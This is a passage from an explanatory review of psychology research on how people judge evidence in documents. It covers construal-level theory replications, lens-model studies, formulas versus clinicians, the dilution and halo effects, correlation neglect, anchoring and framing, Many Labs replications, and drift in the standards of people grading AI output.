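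Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that people evolved to learn from cases they met one at a time, long before anyone used percentages. Others think counts make it easier to see that the women who are ill and test positive are only some of the women who test positive. McDowell and Jacobs found that diagrams help with percentages as well as counts, which fits the second explanation better but doesn't rule out the first.

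These experiments measure how well people produce an answer, and checking one may be easier. If a leaflet lists 8 ill women among 103 with positive results, a reader can confirm the figure by adding up the groups. A reader given only the figure of 8% has to do the whole calculation. Counts could therefore help checkers more than they help problem solvers, but experiments that test only problem solving can't show whether they do.

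Expressing a misleading statistic as counts also doesn't fix it. The prostate leaflet's survival rates would be just as misleading if it gave them as counts of men.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope made a much broader claim about abstraction in construal-level theory, which they began developing in the late 1990s. A construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks about something. They proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely to happen, or done by people unlike themselves. For example, a year before a friend's wedding, a guest might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, she might think about what to wear and how to get there.

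If this were true, someone checking a plan for the distant future might think mostly about its aims and too little about whether the steps would work. Hundreds of published experiments appeared to support the theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's basic prediction for each of the four kinds of distance, using data from 11,775 participants at 78 labs in 27 countries and regions. Each participant read a list of actions and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The researchers measured abstraction by how often people chose the description that gave the action's purpose.

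To test distance in time and space, the researchers repeated well-known experiments from 1998 and 2006. They found no suitable experiments for the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same designs. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number means distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | New effect (95% confidence interval) |
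|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting next year instead of tomorrow | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Moving to a distant city instead of a nearby place | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A dissimilar person acting instead of a similar one | – | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 5% likely instead of 95% likely | – | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only time had an effect that was clearly different from zero in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People who imagined acting next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined acting tomorrow. The original study had 32 participants. Calderon and colleagues calculate that a new study would need about 4,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found.

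The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because of a flaw in the measure. A reviewer had pointed out that the abstract descriptions tend to sound more positive, and ratings by separate groups of people confirmed it. Participants apparently preferred flattering descriptions for people like themselves. After the researchers adjusted for this, the social effect was almost zero (0.006) and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

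### The defenders' reply

In a published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory argue that the project fell short of the usual standards of psychological research. They say that many participants were inattentive, that some weren't native speakers of the language they were tested in, and that some translations lost the original meaning. They also say the methods used to create distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with positive and negative feelings. They cite other large preregistered studies that support the theory. They also report an effect of time both in a reanalysis of some of the project's data and in a new experiment of their own.

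About 17% of the participants couldn't correctly say afterwards what they had been asked to imagine, which is a lot for such a simple instruction. When Calderon and colleagues left these people out, the estimated effect of time was still 0.08, but its confidence interval now just included zero. The size of the effects didn't detectably vary with country or language, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the results everywhere, though some participants may still have struggled with a second language.

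Weak manipulations are a less convincing explanation. Participants rated "next year" as about one standard deviation more distant than "tomorrow", and the gaps for the other kinds of distance were larger. The defenders object that these ratings didn't test the actual manipulations. Each participant rated a brief description of the distance used in an experiment they hadn't taken part in.

Both sides find some effect of time, but they disagree about whether it is large enough to support a general theory of how people think. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about design and measurement, but recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures.

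The problem also extends beyond one set of materials. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reported that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory failed to replicate. The replications had 6,513 participants in total. The 2015 meta-analysis provides little support for the theory, because a later reanalysis put the direct effect of distance near zero after correcting for the selective publication of positive results.

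### Asking for abstract or concrete thinking

The multilab experiments therefore don't support the claim that people overlook flaws in a plan because it concerns the distant future or a faraway place. They didn't measure whether anyone's judgment was correct, so even a larger effect of distance on abstraction wouldn't have established that claim.

The evidence is stronger that people think more abstractly or concretely when asked to. In an earlier test of the same measure, direct instructions to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms changed people's choices by 1.42 standard deviations, many times the effect of any distance. This fits the finding that people rate their understanding of a device lower when they have to think about its parts instead of its purpose. Anyone who wants a reader to examine the steps of a plan can ask about the steps.

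Ignoring details can also be useful. In *Expecting to integrate additional information improves averaging of experience*, Grinfeld, Usher and Liberman (2024) showed 202 online workers rapid series of eight numbers, described as bonuses from an employer, and asked for the average of each series. Some workers expected to learn afterwards how the employer planned to change the bonuses. Their typical error was 8.75 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.65 for the others, and they seemed to overweight the first and last numbers somewhat less. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that these workers formed a more abstract picture of the whole series, but the researchers didn't measure how abstractly anyone was thinking.

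## Can people combine many pieces of evidence into one verdict?

The online workers in Grinfeld's study only had to average eight numbers of the same kind. Someone judging a leaflet has to combine things that don't share a scale, such as a false alarm rate, the name of a hospital and a paragraph about how the test works. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1950s, usually by asking them to predict something with a known answer, such as a diagnosis or a student's grades.

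### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pointed out that people usually judge something from cues related to it, rather than by observing it directly. Researchers using his lens model describe both the truth and the judge's verdict as weighted sums of those cues. By comparing the two sums, they can tell whether the judge uses the right cues, weights them well and does so consistently.

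Suppose a woman rates the accuracy of many health leaflets, and a panel of experts establishes how accurate each one is. She has three cues to go on. The weights below are invented. In this example, the cues are unrelated to each other, and everything has been rescaled to have the same spread.

| Cue | Weight in the true accuracy | Weight in her ratings |
|---|---|---|
| How fully the leaflet reports death rates | 0.6 | 0.2 |
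| How many trials it cites | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| How clearly it is written | 0.2 | 0.6 |

She relies most on the cue that matters least. The lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use to compare studies, shows how much this costs her:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

Here *r* is her achievement, the correlation between her ratings and the truth. *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. *R*ₛ measures her consistency, meaning how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her ratings. *G*, called matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, she notices a useful clue that isn't among the three cues.

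In the example, *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are both about 0.75 and *G* is 0.71. If *C* is zero, her achievement is 0.40. Applying her own weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.53. Using the right weights, but no more consistently than before, would raise it to 0.56. Doing both would raise it to 0.75, the highest achievement possible with these cues.

Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists in 1955. He asked ten of them to estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. According to the Brunswik Society (2025), the median correlation between the psychologists' estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47.

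### How well do people weigh cues?

Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers and found that average achievement, the correlation between people's judgments and the truth, was 0.55. People weighted the cues fairly well (*G* averaged 0.81) and were fairly consistent (0.80), but the cues themselves predicted the truth imperfectly (0.79). Achievement is roughly the product of these three figures, so it is lower than any of them. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, which covers 29 studies, reports a lower average achievement of 0.42, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions.

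People also weighted cues less well when there were more of them, and a two-page leaflet might easily contain dozens. Karelaia and Hogarth found that matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more.

Experts' judgments were no more accurate than novices'. The weights experts gave the evidence seemed to match the truth less well, but this difference disappeared once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for how predictable the tasks were. After the same adjustment, experts were more consistent, but not by enough to make their judgments noticeably more accurate. *C* was also higher for experts (0.17, versus 0.03 for novices), so they may have noticed relevant things that the researchers left out of their models.

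In tasks that allowed learning, practice raised achievement by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. People learned more when researchers told them how the cues related to the truth, but there was no evidence that telling them only the right answer after each trial helped. Readers of health leaflets rarely get either kind of feedback.

### Formulas against clinicians

If people weigh cues imperfectly and inconsistently, a formula might do better with the same information. Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence for this in a 1954 book. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods he compared. In the clinical method, a person thinks informally about the data and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces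 the prediction.

Meehl concluded that formulas predicted better than clinicians. Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most studies therefore showed no large advantage, but a formula that only matches a clinician's accuracy is still cheaper to use.

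Such formulas usually need data on past cases to set the weights. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reported that much cruder formulas also beat human judges. One formula put the cues on a common scale, with higher values always predicting a higher outcome, and gave them all equal weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth in five studies.

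| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (80 graduate students in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 graduate students in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
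| Professors' later ratings of students (an admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| The value of ellipses, set by a formula (participants in an experiment) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | – |

A formula that imitated a judge's own weights did better than the judge in all five studies, because it applied those weights the same way every time. Equal weights did better still, and in three of the four studies where Dawes could compare them, they even beat the weights that best fitted past data, because fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. He suggests preferring fitted weights only when there are at least 15 or 20 past cases for each cue.

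Equal weights work because moderate errors in weighting don't matter much. If two cues are unrelated, totals that count the first twice as heavily as the second correlate 0.80 with totals that do the reverse. In the leaflet example, equal weights would give the woman an achievement of 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.75 and far above the 0.40 she managed on her own.

The admissions result is weaker evidence than the others. Only 23 students had comparable ratings from the committee, and nobody could follow up the applicants it had rejected. If the committee had already screened out the weakest applicants, its ratings would have been less accurate at predicting how the remaining students compared. But the same pattern appears in the studies of grades and diagnoses, where this problem doesn't arise in the same way.

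Dawes concluded that people, especially experts, are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. This is only partly encouraging for non-experts, who may not know what to look at or whether a cue is a good or bad sign. If the woman in the example used equal weights but counted death rates against a leaflet because they made it seem alarmist, her ratings would have no correlation with accuracy.

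### Irrelevant evidence

People make some predictable mistakes when they combine evidence in their heads. One is the dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant information to relevant information weakens people's judgments. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described it in 1981, after finding that people made less extreme predictions about a person when irrelevant details accompanied the useful ones.

An earlier experiment by Shanteau shows the effect with evidence whose value is easy to calculate. There were two boxes of beads, one 70% white and 30% red, the other the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, replacing each bead, and participants estimated the chance that it was the mostly white box. If both boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads make the chance about 84%. The next four beads were white, red, white and red. A white and a red bead cancel out, so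 the chance was 84% again after four beads and after six. Participants' average estimate was 69% after two beads, 64% after four and 61% after six.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people usually mention things because they are relevant. A reader who assumes that every detail in a leaflet is there for a reason is often right. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category. If the details are typical of the category, predictions can become more extreme instead of less. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence wrongly at all. Participants in that study said how strongly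 each piece of evidence favoured one answer over the other, so the researchers could examine the individual judgments as well as the combined one.

If conversation rules cause the effect, telling readers that a document may contain padding should reduce it, but the warning may not help much if people misjudge the individual pieces. Under either explanation, readers could give a serious flaw less weight when they judge it together with pages of harmless detail.

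### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader may also count a claim as four pieces of evidence because four newspapers reported it, even though all four relied on one press release. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2017) tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by paying participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container.

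Four computers produced independent, equally reliable estimates. In one task, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group of participants saw those four numbers, whose average is 7.75. The other group saw the first computer's 12 and the average of that 12 with each of the other estimates, which gave them 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the numbers were made, so they could recover the originals. For example, 6 is the average of 12 and 0. Anyone who just averaged the four numbers they saw would count the 12 several times and answer about 9.9.

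The median answer was 8 in the group that saw the original numbers and 9.1 in the group that saw the averages. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups differed significantly in the direction of double counting. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant who saw averages scored 0.68. But most people either corrected for the repetition almost completely or hardly at all.

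Double counting doesn't always make an answer worse. In this task, it happened to bring people closer to the true number, 10. Such errors cancel out over many tasks, but beliefs swing too far towards the repeated source.

When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payment, participants spent more time on the tasks but neglected the repetition just as much. Simplifying the problem helped. The median score fell to 0.00 with two computers and two messages, but it was 0.25 when participants received more messages from the same two computers, even though the arithmetic was no harder. Most people also answered correctly when they saw both versions of the task, which drew attention to the difference between them, so they could do the arithmetic but often didn't notice that they needed to.

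The participants had a diagram showing where every number came from and had to pass a quiz about it before they started, whereas newspaper readers usually have to discover a shared source for themselves.

### Letting one impression colour the rest

Adding up judgments works best if each is made independently of the others. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 118 undergraduates watched one of two staged interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

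The students didn't realize that their general impression had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold instructor believed the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

Whether an accent is appealing is a matter of taste, so the experiment doesn't show that the halo effect can make people misjudge facts. But the effect could plausibly influence someone rating a leaflet for accuracy, completeness and fairness. If she likes the leaflet, she may give it three high scores and treat them as three reasons to trust it, when all three came from one impression. The students who rated the comprehensive exam's author as better qualified after hearing strong arguments may have done something similar.

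### Long chains of steps

In many arguments, the conclusion depends on every step. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and each is 98% likely to be right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 95% per step, it is about 36%. Each step would have to be about 99.5% likely to be right for that chance to reach 90%.

Errors are not always independent. One misunderstanding may affect several steps, and when errors cluster like this, the whole chain is more likely to be right than if the same error rate were spread independently across steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is between 60% and 98%, reaching 98% if the steps are either all right or all wrong. At 95% per step, the range is 0% to 95%. A reader who is confident about each step therefore knows much less about the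 whole chain than it may seem.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. People overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Their estimates stayed too close to the probability of each event alone.

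For example, if someone draws a marble seven times from a bag in which 90% are red, putting it back each time, the chance that all seven are red is about 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. A person who thinks mainly about the 90% would rather bet on seven reds than on the coin. Similarly, a reader who sees only a 2% chance of error in each of 20 steps may not realize that the chance of at least one error is about one in three.

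People take the separate probabilities into account when they judge how likely two things are to both be true. In a 1976 study, Wyer asked people how likely a person was to have each of two attributes, and how likely the person was to have both. The estimates for having both attributes closely tracked the product of the separate estimates but were consistently higher. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981), Beyth-Marom concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, so the overestimation may have no single cause. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny still describe it as common in *Exploring the overestimation of conjunctive probabilities* (2013).

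### When ignoring evidence helps

Combining all the evidence isn't always best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule called take-the-best for choosing between two options. A person using it starts with the cue that most often points to the right answer. If the options differ on that cue, she chooses the one it favors and stops. Otherwise she moves to the next best cue. For example, a person deciding whether Berlin or Bremen has more people could choose Berlin after recalling that it is the capital, without considering anything else.

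Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule in a computer simulation where the task was to pick the larger of two cities. The rule did at least as well as methods that used all the cues, including multiple regression, the standard way of fitting weights to data. The simulation did not test whether people use the rule.

The rule works best when one cue outweighs all the weaker ones together. Suppose three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. If the first favours one city, the other two can add at most 3 points to its rival, so they can't change the answer. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker cues together can outweigh the first, so stopping early will sometimes give the wrong answer. Simple rules also have an advantage when there are few past cases to estimate the weights from.

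People don't seem to take full advantage of such situations. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, average achievement was 0.51 when each cue outweighed all the weaker ones combined, and 0.66 when all cues deserved equal weight. People in those tasks made estimates instead of choosing between two options, so the results don't directly test take-the-best.

Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80% correctly, and that only nine officers did better. He chose that ratio after the results were known, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is, but the officers had that ratio too.

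A reader who judged the prostate leaflet only by death rates in the two countries would reject its argument, however good the rest of it was. But the reader would have to know that death rates are the right cue, and someone who knows this can probably see the flaw without the rule.

### Scoring the parts separately

The research on formulas suggests a remedy. People can judge each part of a problem separately, which they do fairly well, and then use a fixed rule to combine their judgments.

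The best evidence that people can judge separate pieces of evidence and let a formula combine them comes from a study of doctors by Einhorn, which Dawes describes. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival. The doctors had seen the relevant signs but lost the information when they combined it into one rating. However, the formula's weights came from the patients' survival times, and a non-expert checking a document seldom has comparable data on outcomes.

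The Denver police department had no such data when it chose new ammunition in 1974. Its chief wanted hollow-point bullets because they were more likely to stop an attacker, while opponents said they caused worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and identified three criteria, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that the experts rated better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one the police were using, and the city council accepted it.

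Hammond and Adelman's study shows that scoring by parts can settle an argument. It doesn't show that scoring by parts gives more accurate answers, because they evaluated the chosen bullet with the same ratings they had used to choose it. Neither study involved non-experts or written arguments. The halo effect suggests having different people score different parts, so that one person's overall impression can't affect every score, but neither study tested this.

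The rule for combining evidence also has to suit the problem. Adding scores makes sense when the parts are separate pieces of evidence, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. It doesn't work for a chain of steps that all have to be right. If 19 steps are perfect and one is fatally wrong, the average score is 95%, but the argument fails. A checker should reject a chain if any necessary step fails. If she is only unsure about the steps, she should multiply their probabilities.

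Adding rules fail when the error lies in how the parts fit together. Dawes says weighted sums work well when a higher score on each cue means a better outcome, whatever the scores on the other cues. They can work even when the true value isn't a simple sum. In the study of ellipses, the experimenters calculated each value by multiplying features together, and an equally weighted sum still predicted it almost perfectly, because more of any feature always meant a higher value.

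Contradictions violate this condition. Suppose a medicine leaflet gives the dose once in the text and once in a table, and each may say 5 mg or 10 mg. The leaflet is consistent if both give the same dose. Suppose a reader scores the text *a* if it says 5 mg and *b* if it says 10 mg, and scores the table *c* or *d* in the same way. The two consistent leaflets score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two inconsistent ones score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair has the same total, so no choice of scores can put both consistent leaflets above both inconsistent ones. Someone who scores each statement separately can find nothing wrong with either, like the readers who missed contradictions in Glenberg's texts.

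The prostate leaflet has the same kind of flaw, because its error is in the inference and not in any single figure. A reader could score the inference itself, instead of each sentence, by asking whether the figures measure what the conclusion is about. That is practical for one central inference. But 20 statements form 190 pairs, and some errors appear only when a reader considers three or more statements together, so the reader still has to know which connections to examine.

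## How much do framing, order and comparison change a verdict?

A reader might rate a health leaflet differently depending on the wording of the question, what they read beforehand and whether they have another leaflet to compare it with. Much of the research on these influences belongs to the heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s.

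### Answering an easier question

Researchers in the programme give people a problem whose answer follows from logic or probability theory, then look for errors that lean in one direction. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants read personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some believed the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds of drawing an engineer are 7 to 3 in the first case and 3 to 7 in the second, so the first set of answers should have implied odds about 5.4 times as high, but the two sets were almost the same. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his job, and participants in both conditions gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer. Without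 a sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people answering an easier question than the one they were asked. People judge how much Dick resembles an engineer instead of how probable it is that he is one, and the number of engineers in the group doesn't affect the resemblance. Similarly, people may judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts were generally useful. They also found that trained researchers made similar errors when relying on intuition.

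A reader who can't tell whether a leaflet is right might instead judge whether it looks like a good leaflet. If its facts agree with each other, she may be too confident in her answer. People are more confident predicting the final grades of a student who has only Bs than of one who has a mixture of As and Cs. But facts may agree only because they repeat each other, like newspaper reports based on the same press release.

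### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that people consider before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

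Anchoring may also affect how sure people say they are. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to give low or high values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. The group chose each value so that they saw only a 10% chance of the true figure lying beyond it, but it did so 24% of the time. A second group saw the values and judged the odds that the true figure lay beyond them. Their average estimate was 34%, when the true rate was 26%. The first group was overconfident and the second slightly underconfident about much the same thing, so a checker's calibration depends partly on the form of the question.

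The two researchers thought that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. If so, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no such effect of time in four studies with 898 participants. In two of the studies, which departed from the classic procedure, anchoring disappeared.

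The effect is large with a more conventional procedure. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), known as Many Labs 1, repeated 13 findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Participants told that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants guessed about 1 million on average, while those told it had fewer than 5 million guessed about 3 million. The result shows that people rely heavily on a relevant number. This isn't always a mistake, since both statements were true and people who didn't know Chicago's population had some reason to use them.

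Numbers that happen to be nearby seem to matter much less. In a 2008 experiment, people predicted that a phone called the P97 would make 58% of its sales in the United States, compared with 52% for a phone called the P17. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 6,826 people, who predicted that the P97 would make 50% of its sales in their own region and the P17 would make 49%.

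Another person's or machine's verdict is the more worrying anchor for someone checking a document. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an article about grading AI systems, cites research by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Checkers can avoid this problem by writing down their own verdict before looking at anyone else's, although they may then miss useful information.

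### Framing

Framing effects occur when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the first programme. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

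The two versions therefore differed by 50 percentage points. In Many Labs 1, the difference was just under 30, judging by the reported statistics. Another framing effect also shrank. In the original experiment, 68% of people said they would make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 item, but only 29% said they would do so to save $5 on a $125 item. In Many Labs 2, which updated the prices, the figures were 49% and 32%.

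These experiments show that people are inconsistent, but not which answer is wrong, because someone can reasonably prefer either programme for the disease. By contrast, a reader who accepts a document under one description and rejects it under another must be wrong one of those times.

The wording of the question may also matter. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. This effect was larger in Many Labs 1 than in the original survey. But a closer test gives little support for the idea that asking "should we accept this report?" gets a different verdict from asking "should we reject it?" Shafir's 1993 study had people act as jurors in a custody case between an average parent and one with more extreme good and bad qualities. Among those asked to award custody, 64% chose the extreme parent, and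 among those asked to deny it, 55% chose the same parent. In Many Labs 2, the figures were 45.5% and 47.6%, a small effect in the opposite direction from the one his theory predicted.

### Order

The order of information can change people's judgment even when they receive all of it. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing someone, beginning with "intelligent" and ending with "envious". They formed a better impression of the person than people who heard the same list in reverse. Neither Many Labs project repeated this experiment, but a leaflet that opens with its best evidence might benefit from the same effect.

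Many Labs 1 and Many Labs 2 both tested the order of questions. In a 1950 study, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first said whether communist countries should admit American ones. Many Labs 1 found this effect too, with North Korea as the other country for American participants. In another experiment, people rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.67 when people rated their relationship first and 0.32 when they rated their life first. In Many Labs 2, the effect slightly reversed, with correlations of 0.38 for relationship first and 0.44 for life first.

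One possible explanation is that a first answer affects the second when people would otherwise feel inconsistent, but not when it only brings a topic to mind. Two experiments aren't enough to establish that. Participants in both projects also did the tasks in random order, and the order made very little difference, which is mildly reassuring for someone checking a stack of unrelated documents.

### Seeing one answer or two

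In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A second dictionary lets people judge the number of entries by comparison.

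Hsee found something similar with gifts. People thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, because $45 is expensive for a scarf and $55 is cheap for a coat. Many Labs 2 found a slightly larger effect than the original study, but each participant saw only one gift, so it didn't test whether comparison reverses the preference. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated the gift study and others from the same paper, including comparisons, and described the results as mostly successful.

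A health leaflet's clear writing is like the dictionary's cover, and the completeness of its evidence is like the number of entries. A reader who sees only the prostate leaflet may not notice that it leaves out the death rates. If she also has a leaflet that reports them, she is more likely to ask why the first one doesn't.

But comparison helps readers judge only the features that differ. If both leaflets present survival rates as proof that screening saves lives, reading them together could make the mistake look like common knowledge. Comparison also draws attention to irrelevant differences, such as length. A reader asked which of two answers is better can choose correctly without noticing that both are wrong.

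### Changing standards

Reading many answers in a row can change a checker's standard for a good one. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine software practitioners graded the output of an AI system meant to pick out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistake they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept answers that were mostly proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

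Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and compare it to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong. The later criteria may well be better, but early and late passes no longer mean the same thing. The participants were experienced developers and had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show how common drift is among non-experts.

Later studies have looked for drift over longer periods. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded AI answers in three rounds. Their standards drifted, they continued to disagree, and they tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall impressions. They also gave credit for dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) could separate drift from real improvement because people rated research ideas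 in two waves, with some ideas appearing in both. If ratings of the repeated ideas change, the raters' standards have changed. Anyone grading a long series of documents can check for drift with little extra work by regrading a few of the first ones at the end.

### Which effects replicated?

The table shows, in standard deviations, the effects that the two Many Labs projects retested. A negative number means the result went in the opposite direction from the original.

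| Experiment | Project | Original effect | Replicated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors for four quantities, including Chicago's population | Many Labs 1 | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| "Allow" or "forbid" speeches | Many Labs 1 | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Disease described by lives saved or lost | Many Labs 1 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Order of questions about reporters | Many Labs 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Scarf or coat as a gift | Many Labs 2 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
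| Discount on a cheap or expensive item | Many Labs 2 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Number in a phone's name | Many Labs 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Order of questions about satisfaction* | Many Labs 2 | 0.48 | −0.07 |
| Choosing or rejecting a parent | Many Labs 2 | 0.35 | −0.13 |

*Measured as a difference between correlations, so not comparable with the other rows.

The two anchoring figures aren't comparable either, because the original researchers used a different design and calculated the effect differently.

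In Many Labs 1, ten of the 13 findings replicated consistently. In Many Labs 2, 15 of 28 replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance, and the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Neither project chose its findings at random, so these results don't estimate how much of psychology is true. Results differed much more between findings than between countries, or between laboratory and online samples, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to who took part.

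A 2007 experiment suggested that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully. Participants solved 64% of moderately difficult syllogisms in such a font, compared with 42% in an easy-to-read one. Many Labs 2 repeated the experiment and found no benefit, so there is little reason to think that making a document harder to read helps people find its mistakes.

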